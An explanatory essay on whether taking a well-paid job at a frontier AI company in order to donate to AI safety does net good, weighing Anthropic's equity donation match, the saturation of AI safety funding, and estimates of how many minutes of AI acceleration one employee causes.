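# Earning to Give in Jobs That May Speed Up AI or Cause Harm

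## What is earning to give, and why would it lead someone to an AI company?

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the pay. The idea belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Usually the job is an ordinary one in a field like software, accounting or medicine, and the only question is whether the person would do more good by working for a charity. But suppose a software engineer believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A company building some of the world's most powerful AI systems offers the engineer a job making them more powerful, at several times what a charity would pay. The engineer plans to accept and give half the pay to groups trying to prevent the catastrophe. The donations would provide some protection against the danger,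 but the work might bring it closer.

Companies like this one, which build the most capable general AI models, are called frontier AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Safety work aims to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and people do it inside these companies as well as in nonprofits, universities and government institutes. The line between the two is blurry. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models easier to control, so most researchers count it as a safety technique. But 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that did much to make earning to give famous, acknowledges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the technique also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the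 whole field. Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which dangerous AI systems exist, which leaves less time to prepare for them.

The engineer's plan may not count as earning to give under 80,000 Hours' own definition. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines it as taking a job that pays more than you would otherwise earn, donating much of the extra (typically 20–50% of total salary) to highly effective organisations, and believing the job to be "morally neutral or positive". The usual example is Jeff Kaufman, a Google engineer who earned about $250,000 and gave away about half, enough to pay nearly two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. The table that makes this comparison lists the direct impact of the Google job as "Neutral". When someone who fears AI takes a capabilities job, the dispute is over whether that job's direct impact is neutral. The broader usage, which leaves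 open whether the job does harm, is more convenient here because it doesn't settle that dispute by definition.

### Is it bad to speed AI up?

People who think acceleration is dangerous argue that it leaves too little time to prepare. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that systems much more capable than humans will do what their makers intend. Research on that problem takes years, and so do laws, inspections and security against theft, so a worker who helps dangerous systems arrive sooner leaves everybody less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this simple argument "very powerful" and thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier AI companies add to acceleration, including those that only sell the product or attract investors. One company's progress may also leak to its rivals or push them to hurry, although companies compete for the same chips and staff, so one company's gain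 can be another's loss. The resulting rule of thumb is to avoid work with acceleration as a primary effect until someone has worked out how to build such systems safely.

Others think that an earlier date is neutral, or even better. A reply in the forum thread *Agrippa's Shortform* points to the people whom AI could lift out of poverty or illness, and whom delay would harm. Some people accept the danger but deny that slowing down helps. They argue that the world's stock of computing hardware grows whatever AI researchers do. If researchers hold back for some years, whoever resumes can use all the accumulated chips at once, and capabilities may jump in months instead of climbing over years. That would leave little time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. This is the "hardware overhang" argument, and OpenAI has used similar reasoning to defend releasing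 its products early. 80,000 Hours replies that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, undercut the case by pursuing large ventures in computing hardware. The objection is fair, because the overhang argument may excuse someone who improves algorithms but counts against anyone who adds chips. Some also argue that an unusually responsible company should stay ahead of reckless ones. If such a company exists, this argument can justify helping it, but not all of its competitors too.

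### The jobs at issue

The engineer's offer is only one of several kinds of job that people have in mind when they argue about this:

- Capabilities research and engineering at a frontier AI company, such as training larger models or finding better algorithms. This is the engineer's offer, and the clearest case of acceleration.
- Business and operations roles at the same companies: sales, marketing, communications, fundraising, human resources. 80,000 Hours advises against these, as it does against capabilities roles, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want it to succeed. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert views, singles out fundraising and communications that create hype as doing a lot for capabilities and teaching little that carries over to safety.
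- Safety roles at those companies. These include research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), company safety policies, and protecting models from theft. Someone in such a role can donate too, and has less harm to make up for, if the work really does reduce risk.
- Jobs at the firms that supply chips and cloud computing. 80,000 Hours notes that many of the same considerations apply to Nvidia, which makes the hardware, and to large technology companies such as Amazon and Apple.
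- Trading and banking, the traditional choice for earning to give. The usual worry here is harm to customers and the economy.

### From Wall Street to the AI companies

The case for earning to give began with finance careers, in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (2013) by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours. MacAskill estimated that a typical lifetime salary was more than $10 million in banking or investment and about $2.5 million in the nonprofit sector. A banker who gave away half could therefore pay for two charity workers and still live on twice what either of them earned. MacAskill also argued that the next applicant for a charity job would probably do it almost as well, but the next applicant for the bank job would probably not give away half the salary. Donors could also move their money to the best charities at any time, which matters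 because one guide dog costs $40,000, while curing one person of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25. These arguments persuaded one student to join the trading firm Jane Street and give away 50%.

That case does not address whether the bank does harm. In a companion post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (2013), MacAskill promised to return to the question. A critic writing on the same blog cited a Wall Street veteran's view of mortgage securitisation, the bundling of home loans into tradable products that helped bring on the 2008 financial crisis. The veteran said that to undo the damage, everyone in that industry would have to donate "more than they have ever made." MacAskill's answer, developed in a 2014 paper, was that the damage would mostly happen whoever took the job.

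By then 80,000 Hours was becoming less keen on earning to give, mostly for other reasons. In a straw poll published by 80,000 Hours (2015), four of its staff put the share of altruistic graduates who should earn to give long term at between 10% and 20%. Effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked skilled people more than money. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions to spend, needed staff to spend it well, and research on responsible AI already had major donors. MacAskill regretted having emphasised earning to give so heavily in the early days, not having realised how firmly the idea would stick. One caveat, which has held up well, was that research on responsible AI was so small in 2015 that it might later absorb much more funding. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, replied a month later that the right share for the movement was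 nearer 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, though without much confidence.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, examined harmful careers in detail in 2017. Its default is not to take a career that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. That doesn't rule out many jobs in finance, which are neutral or only wasteful. The default looked even wiser after 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded to earn to give, collapsed amid fraud.

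As AI companies grew and their pay rose, the argument for earning to give began to be applied to jobs there. The 2023 guide to frontier AI companies mentions donations only briefly, as one use for the high pay, and spends far longer on the effects of the work itself. In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its main effort to advanced AI, judging it plausible that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) by 2030. Some insiders had been thinking about donations for years. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) relays a former employee's recollection that an early Anthropic job interview included a question about whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity (his shares in the company) to charity. Donating such shares became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic's stock began trading at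 a record valuation, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### The sum

Most of the disagreements fit into one line of arithmetic:

Net effect = (donations × good per dollar) − (harm done by the work × share that would not have happened anyway) − indirect costs

Donations are the extra money charities receive because the person took this job instead of another. If the engineer would have given $20,000 a year from an ordinary salary, that $20,000 doesn't count. Good per dollar is what the recipients achieve with one more dollar. It falls when they are short of people rather than cash, as 80,000 Hours believed they were in 2015.

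In capabilities jobs, the harm done by the work is mainly acceleration, along with any direct part in building a dangerous system. In a good safety role the harm is negative, which makes it a benefit. The share that would not have happened anyway ranges from 0, if a replacement would have done exactly the same work, to 1, if nobody would have. Economists and philosophers use "counterfactual effect" for the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work, so high replaceability means a low share.

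Indirect costs are harms that come with a job but aren't part of the work itself. The 2017 article lists damage to one's own reputation and that of any movement one belongs to, changes in character, lost motivation, skills that transfer badly, and signaling to others that such jobs are acceptable. A job can also bring indirect gains, such as expertise that later helps with safety work, which reduce the total indirect cost.

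A made-up example shows how easily the net effect can change between positive and negative. An engineer's donations do 10 units of good, and the job does 12 units of harm. If none of the harm would have happened without the engineer, the net effect is −2. If half of it would have happened anyway, the net effect is +4. Counting another 5 units of indirect harm lowers that to −1.

An early version of this calculation, in the post *Show me the harm*, suggested that a finance job would do more good than harm. An average Goldman Sachs employee earned about $500,000 a year, and giving half of that to the Against Malaria Foundation would save roughly 100 lives. The job would therefore do net harm only if one extra employee caused about 100 deaths a year, which is hard to believe. This assumes that saving a life costs $2,500. Kaufman, speaking in 2022, preferred a conservative $5,000, which lowers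 the threshold to about 50 deaths a year, still an implausible number.

The same reasoning doesn't work for AI. There are about 8 billion people alive, so raising the chance of human extinction by one in 80 million causes an average of a hundred deaths. Nobody can rule out that an engineer's year of work raises the chance by that much, or that the engineer's donations lower it by just as much. In the malaria case, there was fairly good evidence on one side and an implausibly large harm on the other. In the AI case, both sides are guesses about the same event, and the answer depends on which guess is larger.

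Some critics argue that doing more good than harm does not make a harmful act permissible, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The 2017 article cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 220 of 931 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The 2023 guide applies the objection to AI jobs, arguing that common sense gives people a strong reason not to do the work themselves, even if it would get done anyway. Some people go further and hold that nobody should help accelerate AI while there is no plan for making it safe, however much they donate.

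Stock complains instead that when a moral theory judges everything by its effects, and money is supposed to bring most of the good ones, people easily persuade themselves that what suits them also serves the general good. The formula may still be right, but people using it will tend to overestimate the good they do. 80,000 Hours shares some of this worry and tells readers to be especially cautious when they stand to gain money or status from the harm, as an engineer who keeps half of a very large salary does.

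## How much money can these jobs send to AI safety?

People who work at frontier AI companies can make large donations. In late 2025 Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Someone who donated half would give $275,000 a year, a little over twice what Jeff Kaufman gave from his Google salary.

Much of the pay at these companies is equity, and nobody can tell from an offer letter what it will be worth. The very large donations come from people whose shares rose after they joined. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, and cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Pollard puts the staff at 5,300, so the average pledge is nearly $9 million. The typical pledge is surely much smaller, because the earliest employees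 hold far more stock than recent ones.

### How shares turn into grants

Turning an equity grant into a donation involves several steps, and each one takes time. Employees' shares vest (become theirs) gradually, usually over about four years, and they lose any unvested shares if they leave. The amount they can donate therefore depends on how long they stay. An engineer who quits after a year because the job seems harmful has only about a year's worth of shares to give.

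Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but most holders face a lockup, a period after a company's stock market debut when insiders may not sell. It lasts up to 180 days and could end sooner, once the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven co-founders may have to wait up to a year, although some of their shares could be released after about 180 days.

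Many donors will use a donor-advised fund, an account in which money legally becomes charitable at once but goes to working charities later, on the donor's advice. This suits someone who has a big tax bill this year but hasn't decided where to give. US law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts, so the money can stay there indefinitely. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider that Anthropic works with, told Pollard that people in AI are already giving, though he has an interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier tech donors, but finds that few tech executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe".

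Anthropic is unusual for its donation match. For staff who joined by 2024, the company adds three shares for each share they give, on up to half of their equity. For those who joined from 2025 on, it adds one share for each, on up to a quarter. The match is paid in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Class N has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, and it generally converts to voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. A charity therefore loses no money by receiving Class N. The other shareholders bear the cost because their slices of the company shrink, as Weinberg concludes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* from figures Anthropic gave prospective investors.

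### What Anthropic's share sale is worth to charity

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell as low as $73.85 the following week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

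All of the promised money is in stock, so its value changes with the share price. TechCrunch made its estimates at about $95 a share. The table below rescales them, along with the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges.

| Promise | At the low, $73.85 | At the offer price, $83 | On 4 December, $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by employees | $18 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion |
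| Company match on those shares | $41 billion | $46 billion | $64 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $70 billion | $97 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $100 billion | $112 billion | $154 billion |

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, a company it has endowed with 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of Anthropic each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If that baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition becomes possible near $124.50 a share. The record share price on 4 December was 33 cents lower. Anthropic hasn't announced when the fund will start paying out.

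The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain item. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Until they do, outsiders shouldn't count on the $154 billion. The employee programme is firmer, since at least some staff have made legally binding pledges.

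Only the employees' pledges and the match matter in deciding whether to take a job, because the fund and the founders' fortunes exist whether or not one more engineer joins.

### A worked example

The amount one person can send through the programme is

Money to charity = equity × share pledged × (1 + match rate)

An employee who joined by 2024 and now holds $4 million in equity could pledge half of it, or $2 million. The 3-for-1 match would add $6 million, so charities would get $8 million, twice the value of the original holding. The employee would keep $2 million before tax.

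A newer hire with $1 million in equity can have only a quarter of it matched. A 1-for-1 match turns that $250,000 into $500,000. The employee could also give away the remaining $750,000 without a match, for a total of $1.25 million. For each dollar of equity, employees on the older terms can send up to four times as much through the programme.

All of these sums rise and fall with the share price. If the early employee's $4 million was calculated at $83 a share, the $8 million would have been about $7.1 million at the November low and $11 million on 4 December.

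An engineer deciding today would get the newer terms, whereas people who cite the 3-for-1 match in favour of AI company jobs usually have early employees in mind. Much of the early employees' wealth also came from growth that is hard to repeat. At $114 a share, Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, so a new hire's shares could rise tenfold only if the company were worth $20 trillion. The $500,000 case is therefore the better guide for someone choosing now, though even that is more than most other jobs would allow.

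OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't published comparable figures for their staff. Google DeepMind pays equity in shares of its publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, so staff can sell or donate the shares soon after they vest. Google has matched employee donations too, but only up to thousands of dollars a year. OpenAI employees can give equity only when the company's rules let them transfer it. Without a match, the person with $4 million who pledges half sends charities $2 million, a quarter of what charities receive when the early Anthropic employee gives up the same amount.

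OpenAI's main charitable money is in the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Like Anthropic's fund, the foundation doesn't grow because one particular engineer takes a job, so its giving doesn't add to the amount an employee can send to AI safety by working at OpenAI.

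### Would the matched shares have gone to charity anyway?

Most of Anthropic's match is new money for charity. Anthropic adds the shares only when an employee gives, and if nobody pledged, investors would own slightly more of the company. Some of those investors have already promised their own stakes to charity, though. The founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund together come to about an eighth of the company, so if the founders keep their word, roughly an eighth of each matched dollar comes out of money already meant for charity.

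A bigger deduction is for the money someone else in the job would have given. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, so the person hired instead might well have pledged too. If that person had a 50% chance of pledging the newer maximum of $500,000, charities would have received $250,000 on average without the donor, so the donor's $500,000 adds only $250,000.

That chance is probably lower for someone hired now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly voiced concern that AI workers are putting money over mission (Fore, 2026). If recent recruits care more about the pay, fewer of them will give much of it away, so a committed donor's pledge makes more difference.

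The deduction also shrinks if only donations to AI safety count. If the alternative employee would have given a fifth of their donations to AI safety, the deduction is $50,000. AI safety then gains $450,000, while global health and other causes lose $200,000. A donor who thinks AI risk is far more urgent than anything else can more or less ignore the $200,000. Other donors have to subtract it, which weakens the case for taking the job because of its match.

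The total must also exclude the $20,000 a year the engineer would have given from an ordinary salary, but that is only $80,000 over four years of vesting, which is small compared with either version of the match.

### How much has reached AI safety so far

Very little of the new money can have reached anyone yet, because most of the shares behind it are still locked. No public breakdown by cause shows what Anthropic's staff gave before the share sale or plan to give after it. Some of those who could sell earlier reportedly used the proceeds to exercise more of their stock options, buying more shares at a price fixed years ago. This can greatly increase what they donate later, but the money they spent on options did not go to charity at the time.

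Most of the giving that is already public is for causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, the first $500,000 of which went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar local causes. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children. These may all be good uses of money, but none is mainly about preventing an AI catastrophe.

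Political donations come closer to funding AI safety. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Its employees have also donated directly to candidates, and Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* lists their top two recipients as Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53. Both state measures make AI companies more open about their safety practices. These political gifts aren't charity, so they don't earn a match, but some staff money is already paying for attempts to reduce AI risk.

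Global health and animal welfare groups are preparing for the billions still to come as eagerly as AI safety groups are. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the moment was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to act on extreme poverty. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has set up separate funds for global health, animal welfare and AI safety that outside donors can join. An engineer who earns to give for AI safety can decide where their own donations go, but neither the $28 billion nor the match on top of it can be counted entirely as money for AI safety.

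### How much the field already has

The table in Manifund's bulletin adds up to about $566 million in grants for AI safety in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The 2026 total is too high. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and the table counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is listed at $200 million, a target it has since removed from its website. But the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even if the real figure is well below $1.85 billion, it is probably at least double the 2025 figure.

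Individual donations look small but not trivial against this total. The newer hire's $500,000 is about 0.03% of expected grants for 2026. The early employee's $8 million is 0.4%, as much as Manifund expects to pass on in the whole year.

Together, the employees' pledges and matches come to about $92 billion at the 4 December price, or 50 times the grants expected in AI safety for 2026. If only a tenth of that money went to the field over ten years, it would add more than $900 million a year, increasing current funding by about half.

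### Why the next dollar may do less

Funders usually pay for the most promising projects first, so additional money goes to weaker ones. The supply of good researchers, managers and founders is also limited, and training more takes years. When funding grows faster than that supply, the extra money sits unspent, raises salaries, or pays for work that funders would have turned down before.

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated this with a scenario model. The model starts from $0.22 billion of strictly defined AI safety spending in 2025 and includes only money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the model, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year, about 4 times the 2025 level.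 Unused money accumulates to about $20 billion by 2032. From 2033 the field can use all the money available, and by 2035 it could use twice as much.

The model's outputs depend heavily on guesses about share prices, payout speeds and how fast organisations can hire, and PierreChuzeville presents them as a scenario, not a forecast. The 2025 baseline is less than half of Manifund's total, presumably because it uses a narrower definition. The main result also leaves out Anthropic's employees, and counting them would make the glut bigger. The model's cautious estimate of their charitable money was $10.9 billion, and they have already pledged more than twice that, before any match.

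One rule of thumb is that every doubling of the field's spending does the same amount of good, so a dollar does half as much good when total spending is twice as large. By this rule, if the field's useful spending grows 4.2 times before the newer hire's $500,000 arrives, the donation does as much good as about $120,000 would have done at the start. The rule is only an assumption, and the drop could be steeper if talent is the real limit.

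There is evidence that modest donations can still fund a lot of AI safety work in 2026. A $1 million funding round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. The average grant was about $30,000. At that average, about $1.8 million more would have funded the rest, though some of them may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't prove that a project is good.

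The larger funders already seem to lack people and organisations more than money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new AI safety groups, offering them anything from $200,000 to over $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on the team that will distribute its AI safety money. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff on AI. Kumar Garg, president of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

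For the engineer, this makes timing matter nearly as much as the amount. Cash donated from a salary in the next few months could reach one of the projects that reviewers endorsed but nobody funded. Equity arrives later, and at the same time for all staff because they are under the same lockup. Its value also depends on the same share price, so if Anthropic's stock soars, they will all have more to give and each dollar will do less, while if it collapses, they will all have less to give when the field needs the money more.

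Not all of the field will get crowded, though. AI company staff may be happy to fund research on how models work, but groups that campaign to halt AI development probably won't get much from them, so donations to those groups may stay valuable for longer. Other groups refuse such money. The Astralis Foundation, for example, which funds work on AI safety in Europe and Asia and hopes to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. New donors might also back projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down, which is useful in a field where one couple supplies most of the money. So a donor who works at an AI company can avoid some of the falling returns by picking neglected recipients, but the most neglected groups may be the ones that want AI companies to stop.

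## How much does one job speed up dangerous AI?

Acceleration is harder to measure than donations. The most useful unit is time, meaning how much sooner dangerous AI systems will exist because one person took one job. An average employee of a frontier AI company probably speeds up their arrival by minutes for each year of work, and a leading researcher may speed it up by hours. Even these small speedups can do a great deal of harm, because the danger in question could kill everyone alive.

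### From a job to an earlier date

Research jobs speed up AI most directly. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer calculations. People at Anthropic sometimes call such an improvement a "compute multiplier", and a multiplier of 2 has the same effect as doubling the computing power for training. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

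That changes which jobs look worst. In 2024, 80,000 Hours had the impression that building ever larger models sped up AI the most, though better algorithms and data might also play substantial roles. If Kaplan is right, an engineer who finds a better training method probably speeds up AI more than one who helps run a bigger training job. Chips still matter to both, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

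People who never work on a model can also speed up AI, because chips cost money. A salesperson brings in customers, the revenue attracts investors, and the company spends the money on more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Fine-tuning models and building applications do little for the next generation of models directly, but they bring in money by improving products. Some of the effect cancels out, though, because companies compete for the same scarce chips.

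One job can also speed up AI through its effect on rival companies. When one company releases a stronger model, the others have a reason to release, hire and invest sooner. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing the whole field together. An engineer who helps one company pull ahead adds to the pressure on the rest, although nobody knows how to measure this effect.

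Safety techniques can also speed AI up, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. This makes the first model more obedient, which is also most of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. Interpretability research might similarly reveal ways to build more efficient models, and developers can train models to do well on tests for dangerous abilities.

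Safety researchers can avoid some of this speedup by studying how a technique fails instead of making it work better. Critics reply that every future method of controlling AI will probably also make it more useful, so researchers who refuse to work on such methods will contribute little to safety. Both points seem right, so safety researchers have to judge each project separately. A capabilities engineer's case is simpler because the purpose of the job is to speed up AI progress.

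### How much do people still matter?

The best evidence on how fast a frontier company is moving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

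Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling in the pace of progress implies about researchers' productivity. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, so they normally supply between half and two-thirds of it. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If those two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, close to the 12 times that staff informally report.

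The same steps show why one more researcher adds so little. Hiring 10% more researchers without adding chips would raise algorithmic progress by about 5% and total progress by about 3%. The extra people have to share the existing chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

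Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives chips even more of the credit than METR does. The argument is that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would buy them more computing power to match, and that counting this purchase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli's model is

Progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

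The exponents are rough estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But if something like this model is right, nearly half the credit for better algorithms belongs to whoever pays for the chips, which makes the sales team's contribution harder to dismiss.

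AI's growing role in research could make an individual engineer matter either more or less. A new engineer adds the work of a whole team of AI agents if the agents need someone to direct them, but only one person's work if they don't. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. So a new engineer there probably still adds a team's work, but that may not be true for long.

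### Twenty-three minutes

Suppose that one company's work over a year brings dangerous AI forward by 90 days, compared with a world in which that company did nothing for the year. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn in July 2026, which came to 5,567, or about 5,600. Then

90 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 5,600 people ≈ 23 minutes

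On average, each employee accounts for about 23 minutes of speedup per year of work, or about an hour and a half over the four years an equity grant takes to vest.

The 90 days is a guess, since nobody has measured how much progress the rest of the industry would fail to make up if one company stopped. The average employee's share changes in proportion to that guess, from less than 3 minutes if the figure is 10 days to 94 minutes if it is a full year.

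Forecasts of the effect of a company's deliberate slowdown give some sense of scale. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. At the same ratio, an engineer who gets a pretraining run finished one day early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by roughly 70 to 100 minutes.

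Measures that slow the research itself cause much longer delays. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. These estimates all come from related models by people who want a slowdown, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Still, if they are even roughly right, a job that makes everyone's experiments run faster is more harmful than one that gets a single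 model released early.

### Researchers and recruiters

The 23 minutes are an average over people with very different jobs. The table below splits the same 90 days among three groups. The headcounts and shares are invented, but they have to add up to 5,600 people and 90 days, which rules out some guesses. For example, 200 researchers can't each account for a day, because that would total 200 days.

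| Group | People | Share of the 90 days | Time per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | 50 | 30% | 13 hours |
| Other capabilities researchers and engineers | 1,950 | 50% | 33 minutes |
| Everyone else, including sales and recruitment | 3,600 | 20% | 7 minutes |

Leading researchers are paid far more than others because a better training method improves everything that runs on the company's chips. Economists describe a related pattern, the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to enormous differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* illustrates it with pop singers. It may therefore make sense for an AI company to pay millions for a researcher who is only slightly better than the next one. For the same reason, someone with an extraordinary offer from an AI company shouldn't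 be reassured by how little the average employee speeds up AI.

The estimate of 33 minutes for an ordinary engineer is probably too high, because it is an average share of the total, not the amount one more person adds. In Tadepalli's model, an extra researcher sharing the same chips adds only 55% of the average, or about 18 minutes. If the company buys more chips to match, the figure returns to 33 minutes.

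A recruiter's effect comes through other people, so 7 minutes may be far too low. Someone who fills 20 research posts a year, each a month sooner than the company otherwise would have, adds 20 months of researchers' work. At 33 minutes per researcher per year, that is about 55 minutes, more than most researchers account for themselves. These minutes are also counted in the researchers' own totals. When a result depends on two people, it counts in full as the effect of each, so counterfactual effects needn't add up to 90 days. If the recruits would otherwise have gone to a rival, the rival slows down, which cancels most of the 55 minutes. The engineer's own minutes also shrink if somebody equally good would have taken the job.

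Cotra warns that naively extrapolating METR's findings gives superintelligence within a year. An engineer who believes this and starts work today should expect to have at most about a year to have an effect, so the total speedup would be closer to 23 minutes than to an hour and a half. But only about a quarter of the equity would vest in that time, and the donations would reach safety groups after most of the engineer's work had taken effect.

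### From minutes to risk

Turning time into harm takes one more number, the risk that a year of extra preparation would remove:

Expected deaths = years brought forward × risk removed per extra year × people alive

Suppose that one more year to prepare would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point. Then the average employee's year of work, which speeds up AI by 23 minutes (0.000044 of a year), would raise that chance by about 1 in 2.3 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 3,500 expected deaths. Speeding up AI by 39 seconds would cause 100 expected deaths, the number that once seemed implausibly high for a year's work at Goldman Sachs.

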